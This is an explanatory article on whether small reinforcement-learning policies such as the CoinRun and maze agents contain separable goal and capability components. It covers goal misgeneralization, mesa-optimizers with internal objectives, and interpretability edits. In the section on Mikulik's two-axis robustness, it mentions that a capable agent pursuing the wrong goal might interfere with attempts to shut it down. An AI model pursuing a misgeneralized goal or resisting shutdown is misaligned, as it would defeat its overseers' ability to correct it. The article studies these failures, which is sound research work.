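# Do small neural policies have separate goal and capability components?

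## What is a small neural policy, and why are its goals and capabilities spoken of separately?

A small neural policy is a neural network with a few million adjustable numbers that plays a simple video game. It takes the current screen image as input and outputs a probability for each available move. AI safety researchers have studied a handful of these networks closely because some of them fail in an odd way when the game changes. One network was trained on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the network still steered the player past the obstacles, but it generally ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. People usually say that the network's capabilities carried over to the changed game but its goal did not. This treats the goal and the capabilities as two things, but it is far from clear that the network contains anything corresponding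 to either.

### Policies, rewards and training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns an observation $o$ into a probability $\pi(a \mid o)$ for each action $a$. Nobody writes this rule by hand. A training algorithm adjusts it, over millions of steps of play, to raise the total reward that the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

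$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) set the discount $\gamma$ at 0.999 in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the study behind the coin result. So a coin worth 10 points that is 100 steps away counts for about 9 points now.

Their networks have two outputs on top of a shared body. The actor is the policy and chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. During training, an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization compares the outcome of an action with the critic's estimate. The action becomes more likely in that situation if the outcome was better than estimated, and less likely if it was worse.

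The trained actor picks its moves without using the critic's output, so the division between critic and actor is not a division between goal and skill. The actor doesn't use the reward either, which shaped the network's weights only during training. Whatever determines where the trained player heads must therefore be in the weights, along with everything the network can do.

### Inside the network

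The most closely studied example is a network that Langosco's group trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It takes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 numbers) as input and outputs a probability for each of five actions (up, down, left, right, do nothing).

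A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds the results to get a single number, called an activation. The full grid of activations from one filter is a channel. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a patch of yellow responds to it anywhere on the screen, and its channel is a rough map of where the yellow is. Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier ones, so they can detect more complicated things than colour. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. The weights stay fixed after training while the activations change with each image, and a researcher can edit either.

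These networks have no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. Any planning they do must start afresh at every step and finish within a single pass through the layers.

These policies are tiny by the field's standards. The maze network has 3.5 million parameters, while Gopher, a language model also discussed in the literature on misdirected goals, has 280 billion, or 80,000 times as many. Even the maze network is too large for anyone to tell what it does from its weights, but a few people can inspect every channel in a layer by eye.

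### The games, and what it means to change them

The games come from Procgen, a set of sixteen that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level at random, within rules. In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks that guard a gem.

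Researchers introduced random levels to keep agents from memorizing. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, the agents became competent on the first several, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing. Even with varied levels, agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 before they did about as well on new levels as on the training ones. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000, so a memorized list of moves can't easily explain how their networks behaved.

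The level generator defines a probability distribution, and each new level from the same generator is a new draw from it. In a distribution shift, the test levels come from a different generator. Langosco and colleagues made small shifts of this kind. In one game they trained with the coin always against the right-hand wall, and in another with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tested with the coin or cheese placed anywhere. They also turned Heist into a game called Keys and Chests, which rewards the agent only for opening chests. There they trained with twice as many chests as keys and tested with twice as many keys as chests.

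*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of the same network's weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. The training score doesn't distinguish between them, so which one training produces depends on which solutions the network and the algorithm favour, and partly on the random numbers from which training began.

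### Where the distinction came from

The idea that such a change might affect a policy's goals and capabilities differently took its present form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper is mainly about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the model. That internal objective need not match the base objective, the one used in training.

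Their toy example is a maze game in which every door seen in training is red. One possible objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and another, $O_{\text{alt}}$, gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red. In training, the two rewards are always the same. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it might go reliably to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. In the second case, they wrote, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not."

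Hubinger and colleagues also introduced the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a system appears, from its behaviour, to be optimizing. Formally, it is the objective an observer would recover through perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A system can have a behavioural objective without doing any internal search.

Mikulik (2019), who co-wrote the paper, developed its remark about capabilities in *2-D Robustness*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum. Robustness usually means how well a system keeps working outside its training distribution, and it can be measured by the drop in performance on the base objective. Mikulik proposed replacing this single measure with two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". A system that simply breaks in a new setting has failed on the first axis, while one that competently achieves something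 else has failed on the second. Mikulik thought the second failure was more dangerous because a capable agent might, for example, interfere with attempts to shut it down. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because for some systems total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

Mikulik admitted that neither axis had an obvious measure. A commenter, William_S, suggested measuring capability by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new setting, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting the training steps it needs to catch up with the original. Inferring the reward is the hard part, and the whole method depends on it.

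*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the axes separately. An agent is capability robust if it does well on its own behavioural objective outside the training distribution. It is objective robust if the best possible policy for that behavioural objective would also be acceptable under the base objective. Skill is therefore measured against the behavioural objective instead of the training reward. The CoinRun agent counts as skilful because it is scored on reaching the end of the level, an objective that observers attributed to it after watching it play.

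The experiments followed in 2021. Langosco's group first called their finding "objective robustness failure", then adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" for the 2022 conference version from Shah and colleagues, whose own paper came out that October. By the group's definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it scores badly after the change because it still acts competently but seems to pursue a reward other than the one it trained on. Their formal version of the definition compares how well a goal-directed model and a goalless one explain the agent's path. They say explicitly that goal misgeneralization can happen without a mesa-optimizer, and that their experiments do not show one.

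Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it learns to follow a partner that knows the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that always takes a wrong order, it competently followed that partner around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. It scored worse than it had with the flipped view, and worse than an agent that stood still or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

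The distinction is still in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives CoinRun as its example of goal misgeneralization and contrasts it with goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what the designers wanted. In CoinRun the objective was right, since the agent was rewarded if and only if it got the coin.

### The two-by-two picture

If each axis is cut into "carries over" and "does not", there are four cases.

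| | Goal carries over | Goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Capability carries over | An apple-gathering agent plays long games as well as the short ones it trained on | The CoinRun agent crosses the level and passes the moved coin |
| Capability does not carry over | A robot has the right reward function, but its search is too weak to find a good plan in a new setting | The CoinRun agent faces a moved coin and a picture with altered contrast |

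The apple-gatherer comes from another game of Shah and colleagues, in which apples earn points, monsters cost points and shields destroy monsters. An agent trained on 100-step games did almost exactly as well in 200-step games as an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on only 25-step games had rarely encountered a board without monsters. In the 200-step games, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples, though it still collected some. Its goal had carried over in part. Mikulik's axes allow for such partial cases, which the four boxes leave out.

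The robot example comes from the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, where a reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. The last case is a constructed example that combines the moved coin with a change in image contrast. Langosco and colleagues presented the contrast change separately in their conference slides, where it was enough to cause a capability failure.

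The bottom row is harder to fill than the top because an agent that performs badly reveals very little about its goal. We know the robot's goal only because engineers wrote the reward function, and we infer the CoinRun agent's goal from a different test in which it could still play.

Describing goals and capabilities as two axes suggests that a policy has two separable parts, one that fixes what it pursues and another that supplies the skill, so that either could change while the other stayed the same. Some agents are built this way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, which has one learned model that predicts how the world will change and another that predicts reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines its plan according to the reward it estimates for each. If the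 reward model is biased, a better world model can make the agent's behaviour worse, because it plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. The CoinRun and maze networks have no such division in their design, though training might have produced one in their weights. Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question how far single networks of this kind plan towards internally represented goals.

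The distinction can be useful even if a policy does not decompose into a planning algorithm and a reward function. A reader of Mikulik's post asked why, in that case, one should prefer two dimensions to one. The reply was that people can often tell incompetence from a wrong aim because they have evidence beyond the behaviour itself. For instance, they can retrain the system a little and see whether the missing skill appears quickly. The two failures may also change differently as systems become more capable, since incompetence should become rarer while a wrong aim may do more harm. Shah and colleagues' definition likewise requires no internal representation of a goal. Their sphere-visiting agent did more damage when it followed the wrong partner than when its view was upside down, whether or not its network contained anything that could be called a goal.

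## What would it take for a policy to split into a goal and a capability?

When people say that a policy splits into a goal and a capability, they may mean only that its behaviour can be described as the skilled pursuit of something, or they may mean that a little more training would redirect the policy without making it less skilled. They may also mean that the network contains a variable that sets the target, or that it uses different weights to choose the target and to reach it. One of these claims can be true of a policy when another is false, which is easiest to see in programs simple enough to describe in full.

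### Three programs on a grid

On a grid of five columns and five rows, the player starts at the left end of the middle row and a coin lies at the right end. Each turn, the player moves one cell up, down, left or right. Nothing varies in training, so the best route is always four steps to the right, and three quite different programs can produce that route.

A lookup table stores one move for every possible picture of the grid. Training has set the entries to "right" for the four pictures that appeared in it, and the other entries keep their arbitrary initial moves. A reflex ignores the picture and always outputs "right". A planner stores the location of a cell in a variable, $g$. It finds the shortest path from the player to that cell, avoiding any walls in the picture, and takes the first step. Training has set $g$ to the right end of the middle row.

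Nobody watching the training levels could tell the three apart. They come apart when something changes.

| | Lookup table | Reflex | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin moves to the top right corner | Makes arbitrary moves, because every picture is new | Walks to the right end of the middle row and misses the coin | Walks to the right end of the middle row and misses the coin |
| A wall blocks the middle cell of the row | Makes arbitrary moves | Takes one step, then pushes against the wall | Goes around the wall and arrives in six steps |
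| Someone edits the program | Rewriting an entry changes one move in one picture | Replacing "right" with "up" sends the player to the top edge | Changing $g$ sends the player to any chosen cell, around any walls |

When the coin moves, the reflex and the planner fail in exactly the same way, although only the planner has a variable for its destination. A planner that reset $g$ to the coin's position each turn would have collected the coin. So moving the coin shows what the player's destination depends on. Finding out whether the program represents a destination at all requires the wall or the edit.

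Psychologists worked out similar tests for animals. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* turns two of Tolman's maze experiments with rats into grid problems. In one, the animal explores a maze, then learns where a reward is, and the experimenter checks whether it immediately takes the shortest path there. In the other, a barrier blocks a route the animal has already learned. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat the ability to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. If a rat stops going to the old location of its water after very little retraining, researchers take that as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, they call the behaviour a habit. By this test, the planner with a fixed $g$ looks habitual when the coin moves and goal-directed when the wall appears.

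### Four senses of factorization

A policy factorizes descriptively if a reward function and a rule for turning rewards into moves (a planner–reward pair) together reproduce its behaviour. All three programs factorize in this sense, because every policy does. Suppose the reward is 1 for the move the program makes in a given picture and 0 for every other move, and the rule is to take the move with the highest immediate reward. This pair reproduces even the lookup table's arbitrary moves. Many other pairs would too, so a descriptive factorization is informative only if something limits which rewards and rules are allowed.

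A policy factorizes by tuning if a little further training changes its target and leaves its skill intact. This is close to the provisional definition of capability that Shah and colleagues use. They count a model as capable of a task if it can be "quickly tuned" to do that task well in the situation at hand, where "quickly" is relative to learning the task from scratch. They take the definition from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Under that paper's definition, a model is capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, or "model surgery" can bring the ability out, as long as the technique draws on a latent ability rather than adding a new one. The definition was useful for Codex because, when the prompt contained subtle bugs, the model wrote worse code than it was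 able to.

Shah and colleagues then define a goal in almost the same terms. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning. So on their account goals and capabilities are both tasks, and the goals are the capabilities that show without tuning. For the agent that gathered too many shields, they list "collect apples and shields" as the goal, and collecting apples, collecting shields and dodging monsters as the capabilities. These definitions do not divide the policy into two parts. The tuning sense of factorization also requires the old skill to survive the tuning, but their criterion tests only whether the model picks up the new task quickly.

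On the grid, the lookup table fails. Training leaves its entries for a new coin position as arbitrary as they were at the start, so learning to reach that position takes as long as learning from scratch. The reflex passes to a small extent because a few updates could turn "right" into "up" while preserving its only skill, walking in a straight line. The planner passes if the training algorithm can adjust $g$.

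How much tuning counts as quick, and what kind, is an open matter. Shah and colleagues call it "a thorny question" in their example of a flight-booking assistant. The assistant gives each flight a score,

$$\theta_{\text{cost}}\,\phi_{\text{cost}} + \theta_{\text{stops}}\,\phi_{\text{stops}} + \theta_{\text{night}}\,\phi_{\text{night}},$$

and picks the highest. Its user, Alice, dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which also predicts her past choices, because in each of them she took a non-stop flight over flights with a stop and the heavy penalty on stops settled the matter. Given new flights, it books an expensive one at night. Shah and colleagues simply stipulate that rewriting the three numbers counts as quick tuning. The assistant is then capable of picking the most expensive flight (weights of 1, 0 and 0), but not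 the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for that.

Trained networks rarely have such neat weights, and tuning them means more gradient descent. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studied fine-tuning in small language models with known abilities. When a model already had an ability relevant to the new task, fine-tuning changed it only slightly. When fine-tuning seemed to have removed an ability, a little training on some of the original data restored it. This supports the idea that abilities can persist when a network's use of them changes, but it doesn't show that the network stored a goal separately.

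A policy factorizes representationally if one can write it as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = f(s, g),$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $g$ is a variable inside the policy and $f$ is everything else, and if editing $g$ moves the target while the player stays competent at reaching it. The formula alone would be empty. One could let $g$ be the entire lookup table and let $f$ be the instruction to read out the right entry, and any policy would fit. The condition about editing is what gives the claim content, and it holds to different degrees. The planner meets it for all 25 cells, with or without walls. The reflex meets it for the four edges of an empty grid, since its stored direction plays the part of $g$, but it has so little skill that there is almost nothing for $f$ to do. Anyone who claims a representational factorization therefore needs to say which targets and which situations it covers.

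A policy factorizes structurally if one set of weights fixes the target and another set turns the target into moves, so that a researcher could replace either set without affecting the other's job. The planner, written as ordinary code, meets this condition because it stores $g$ in its own place in memory and the path-finding routine is separate code. A neural network trained to imitate the planner might not meet it, since the network could encode $g$ as a pattern across hundreds of units that also respond to walls, and every weight might contribute to both jobs. Editing along that pattern would still change the target, even though the network doesn't factorize structurally.

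The four senses can only partly be ranked by which implies which. Every policy factorizes descriptively, so the descriptive sense follows from the other three but implies none of them. A structural factorization usually brings a representational one with it, because whatever the goal weights pass to the skill weights can serve as $g$. But if the skill weights received only one value of $g$ in training, the player may become helpless when given another. A representational factorization doesn't guarantee a structural one either, as the network imitating the planner shows.

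A representational factorization makes a tuning factorization possible, since a small change to whatever sets $g$ would change the goal. But gradient descent might not find that change and might alter the skill weights instead. If a direct edit counts as tuning, as with the flight assistant, then a representational factorization implies a tuning factorization by definition. A policy that can be retuned quickly, however, need not contain a goal variable. Suppose a network has learned to recognize walls and corridors but steers by a collection of unrelated habits. Further training could replace those habits quickly because the network already has the visual features. The target would change and the skill would soon return, even though the network never contained a $g$.

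### Policies with a goal input

Engineers can avoid searching for a hidden goal variable by giving the policy its goal as a second input. Such a policy is called goal-conditioned and is written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), every goal has its own reward function, each episode begins with a randomly drawn goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. For the grid, this would mean training with the coin in every possible cell and giving the network the coin's location as $g$. After training, a user could redirect the player by changing $g$ to a different cell.

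If such an agent does well on enough different goals, its capability component must contain something substantial. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of how the environment works, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) derives the model from the policy and its goals. It proves that if an agent's performance stays within a set margin of the best possible across a sufficiently diverse range of simple goals, its policy contains an accurate predictive model of the environment that can be extracted. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) did a related extraction using the future-reward estimates of an agent controlling a two-jointed arm, and four goals were enough to recover an accurate model. Across networks of different sizes, better-performing agents had more accurate models, with a rank correlation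 of −0.98 between performance and the model's error. The theorem requires a variety of goals, so it gives no such guarantee for a network trained on only one.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the form $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ also covers a bank of separate policies, with $g$ selecting which one to run. For example, a policy made of 25 lookup tables, one for each target cell, could reach whichever cell $g$ specified on an empty grid. But the tables would share no skill, and each would need separate retraining if a wall were added.

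A goal input also doesn't mean that a policy has separate weights for goal and capability. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) describes two designs for networks that estimate future reward from a state and a goal. One joins the state and goal into a single list of numbers at the input, and the other processes them in separate streams before combining the results. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* that all the goal-representation methods they know of give the policy a single list. Every layer then mixes state and goal, so the policy can separate goal from capability in its representations without separating them in its weights.

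Even with a separate goal code, the designer can choose how much of the planning to build into the code. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) encodes a goal as the list of its distances from every other state, and proves that this is enough information for an optimal policy. On the grid, the code for a cell would be 25 step counts. A player with that list hardly needs to plan, since it can step to the neighbouring cell with the lowest count. If $g$ is just a pair of coordinates, $f$ has to do the same planning. The two policies behave identically, but they divide goal from capability in different places.

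Sakib and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks can cope with the work on either side of the split between goal and capability. The researchers gave simulated robots exact maze distances as goal codes, then corrupted the codes with noise. In one large maze, average success stayed within 7.6 percentage points of the uncorrupted level under all sixteen corruptions, including some that reversed the order of distant goals. Because the noise stayed fixed throughout training, each goal kept a stable code, and the rest of the network could presumably learn what it stood for. Adding a richer encoding of the robot's own position had a much larger effect, raising success in that maze from 32% to 84% with one of the two learning algorithms.

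A network can also learn to ignore its goal input. This has become a practical problem for robots that take a camera image $v$ and a written instruction $\ell$. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain it with Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v) \cdot \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

If each scene in the training data always goes with the same instruction, the image already predicts $\ell$ and the action adds no information about it. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal and cancel, which leaves $p(a \mid v)$, a policy that depends on the image alone. Lian and colleagues trained a model without any instructions. On a set of tasks where the scene was enough to identify the task, it succeeded 90.2% of the time, against 97.8% for a model with instructions. On another set, where one scene went with several tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time,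 against 97.4%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different robot policy given unreadable instructions. The policy completed 10% of tasks where the scene was ambiguous, and between 82% and 100% where it was not.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, examined the internals of policies with this problem. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. Four policies in simulation still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in at most 13%. Yet simple classifiers trained on the networks' activations could accurately identify which object the new instruction named. This information had some influence on the networks' intermediate predictions, but it rarely determined what the robot reached for. A network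 can therefore represent a target without having a goal component. To establish that a variable is a goal component, a researcher has to change it and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

### Successor features

Successor features separate the goal from the skill by algebra. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed them for agents whose rewards change while the environment stays the same. The method describes each step by a short list of features, $\phi$, and assumes that the reward for the step is a weighted sum of them, $\phi \cdot w$. The value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on is the expected sum of the discounted rewards. Since $w$ is the same at every step, it factors out:

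$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_1 + \gamma\phi_2 + \gamma^2\phi_3 + \dots\right] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

The vector $\psi$ predicts how much of each feature the player will encounter, with later encounters counting for less. The vector $w$ gives the worth of each feature. The player takes the action with the highest $Q$.

Suppose the features are "reaches the coin" and "reaches the right edge", and that at some cell the agent has learned

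$$\psi(\text{right}) = (0.2,\ 0.9), \qquad \psi(\text{up}) = (0.8,\ 0.1).$$

With $w = (0, 1)$, only the edge matters. Going right is worth 0.9 and going up is worth 0.1, so the player goes right. With $w = (1, 0)$, only the coin matters. Going right is worth 0.2 and going up is worth 0.8, so the player goes up. Changing the two numbers in $w$ changed the player's action without any change to $\psi$. This looks like a factorization in all four senses, with $w$ as the goal component and $\psi$ as the capability component.

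It can work well in practice. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a four-room maze where the values of three kinds of object changed 250 times. Their agents earned more than twice the average reward of an agent that reused its old policies in a different way. In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) moved a goal around the four corners of a ten-by-ten grid. An agent using successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for an agent that learned $Q$ directly.

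But $\psi$ already contains some of the goal. It predicts what the player will encounter if it follows a particular policy after the first move. The superscript $\pi$ denotes that policy, which was learned for an earlier goal. Suppose the coin in the five-by-five grid is two cells above the start, and the player learned $\psi$ while always going right. If it goes right first, it never meets the coin. If it goes up first, the old policy then turns it right, and it passes underneath the coin. The coin entry of $\psi$ is therefore 0 for both moves, so setting $w$ to $(1, 0)$ makes both worth 0 and gives the player no reason to go up. The 0.8 in the earlier example assumes a policy that continues to the coin after going up.

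Lehnert and colleagues got a good result only when they made the agent explore at random again after each change of goal. When they held exploration at a constant rate, the agent learned to reach the first goal, then ran into the 200-step time limit on the next ones. It did well again only when a goal like the first came back. They concluded that $\psi$ does not transfer between optimal policies and can only give the agent a starting point for learning a new $\psi$.

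Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store a separate $\psi$ for each of several policies, trained for different goals, and to rate each action by the best value that any of them gives it. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one for a new goal $w_i$ by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w_i - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right),$$

where $w_j$ ranges over the goals already learned, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector and $\epsilon$ is the error in the stored values. The guarantee is good for goals close to an old one. For the switch from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and no error, the bound is about 28. A coin that pays 1 point once can't cost the player more than 1 point, so here the guarantee is worthless.

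Adding a wall to the grid causes a different problem, because $\psi$ also depends on the layout. In the simulations of *Predictive representations*, an agent that stored successor predictions for each location immediately found the shortest path to a newly placed reward, but it still headed for a barrier that blocked its route. A second agent recomputed its predictions from a step-by-step model of the maze and took the detour correctly. This second agent failed when a larger reward appeared in a part of the maze that its old policy avoided, because its predictions were still based on that policy.

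The choice of features also limits the possible goals. No setting of the two weights for coin and edge will send the player to the top left corner. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the example of a reward that peaks when a feature has some preferred value and falls off on either side. A weighted sum can only approximate such a reward poorly. A designer can always add a feature that equals the missing reward, but must do so before the agent learns $\psi$.

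## Does the CoinRun agent keep its skill while its goal changes?

The CoinRun agent's developers trained it for 200 million steps with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested it on new levels with the coin in random places. In the first version of their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) divided the failed runs into two kinds. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and as an objective failure if it missed the coin but reached the end.

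The agent still collected many coins, because a player heading right will run into some of them by accident. To estimate how many, the group made the coin invisible. The agent missed the visible coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so it did respond slightly to the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward, averaged over ten training runs, whether or not the coin was visible. They used a different training algorithm and gave the network a memory, so the slight response to the coin may depend on such details.

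Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, also compared an agent trained by the original recipe with a program that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. On levels with moved coins, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the program got it 55.50% of the time. They think it plausible that the difference comes from the agent avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their levels, the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

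Coins are a poor measure of skill here, since a player can pick one up early and die soon after, so the agent may be more skilled than these figures make it look. Even when the coin is in its usual place, a middling score is weak evidence of skill. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that random button presses scored 3.28 points out of 10 on CoinRun's easy setting, while agents trained for 8 million steps scored 5.72. The same agents scored 3.57, statistically indistinguishable from random play, when they always took their most probable action instead of drawing one at random from their probabilities. Langosco's agents trained 25 times as long, on the hard setting. A comparable network that Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI examined in 2020 failed only about 1 level in 200 with the coin at the end, which takes real skill. In the recordings of moved-coin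 levels, the player still clears obstacles.

The group also trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training levels. At 2%, the share of test runs in which the player passed the coin and reached the end had already fallen by about two thirds. Deaths and stuck runs became somewhat more common, perhaps because looking for a coin is harder than running to a wall. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level. The resulting agent went for coins anywhere in the level. Evidently, small changes to the training levels are enough for these networks to learn to use the coin's position. But each setting produced a new agent, so the experiments compare different networks with different goals and don't show one network changing its goal while keeping its skill.

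### The critic stops at the wall and the actor doesn't

The critic estimates how good the current situation is, so it seems a natural place to look for a goal. In the 2022 version of the paper, Koch and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, though the group acknowledged that the coin might still have some influence.

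Koch and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the player was touching the wall, before going through it. In all 114 runs where the player reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, whereas an actor that followed the critic's estimates would have made the player stop at the wall or return to it. Koch and colleagues conclude that although training rewarded reaching the coin, the critic learned to favour the wall and the actor learned to move right.

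The critic can't hold the goal that directs the player, because the trained actor doesn't use the critic. The actor does direct the player, but it outputs only a probability for each button, and the wall test gives no sign that it stores a destination. The player would behave the same way whether it always favored moving right or was heading for some place far to the right that it never reaches.

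The actor and critic share a network body, which makes their disagreement about the wall more informative. If that body computed a target that both relied on, we would expect them to agree. They may agree on ordinary levels and disagree only in a situation as strange as a wall the agent can walk through, but there is no sign of a single goal variable that the whole network uses.

More generally, actors and critics tend to learn different information when they have separate bodies. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained them this way in Procgen games and measured what each learned. Compared with a shared body, the critic's features held 35% more information about which training level the player was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The critic's features also made it much easier to tell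 whether two frames were consecutive, while the actor's lost nearly all of that information.

To explain this, Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compressed representation that still lets the actor play perfectly has only two states, "accept" and "reject". Such an actor would do its job without representing the job's purpose. Real actors are less compressed. In the same Procgen measurements, the separate actor's features held 37% more information about future reward than the shared ones did. A competent actor might therefore contain information about future reward, but it doesn't need a goal to be competent.

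### What an edit can remove

Hilton's group studied the layers underneath, using a network with five convolutional layers trained for about 2 billion steps on the original CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version. To find what the critic's estimate depended on, they raised one layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and added up each activation's contribution along the way. In the third layer, they could sort most of the contributions into a few features that matched objects in the game, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The other layers were much harder to interpret.

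They then tried to blind the network to one kind of object at a time. A feature corresponds to a direction $v$ in the layer's activations, and the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes whatever lies along that direction and leaves the rest alone. Multiplying the next layer's filters by $P$ cuts that layer off from the feature. In practice this came close to switching off a single channel. The group ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the player.

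| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left other failures about as common as before. The edit for enemies moving left was slightly less selective, probably because enemies turn around. Neither edit blinded the network completely. The unedited network failed 32.20% of levels when buzzsaws were truly invisible, so the edited one must still have been detecting many of them in some other way. The group repeated the procedure but could not get beyond about 50% blindness without damaging other abilities.

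This is good evidence that the network handles different hazards separately enough for someone to damage one response without damaging the rest, but much weaker evidence about a goal. The edited agent still tried to reach the same place and was only worse at surviving on the way. Evidence for a separate goal component would be an agent that heads somewhere else but dodges buzzsaws as well as before. Hilton's edits also only removed something. Sending the agent to a new destination would require replacing the old value with a different one, which may not be possible even in a network where removal is.

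### The coin feature

A network can have a coin detector that feeds into its estimate of success and still not head for the coin. In Hilton's published network, a visible coin raised the critic's estimate on ordinary levels, as one might expect if the coin were its goal. But when Langosco's group ran that network on levels with moved coins, it went past them to the end, just as their own had.

The training levels help to explain this. The player is always in the centre of the screen and coins were always ahead of it, so no coin appeared in the left half of a training image. Once the player has jumped over a moved coin, the coin is in that left half. The coin feature also responded strongly to a small square in the corner of the screen that turns white when the player is running right at full speed. In training, a coin, a long wall and a fast run to the right tended to occur together, and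 the network did not have to distinguish them.

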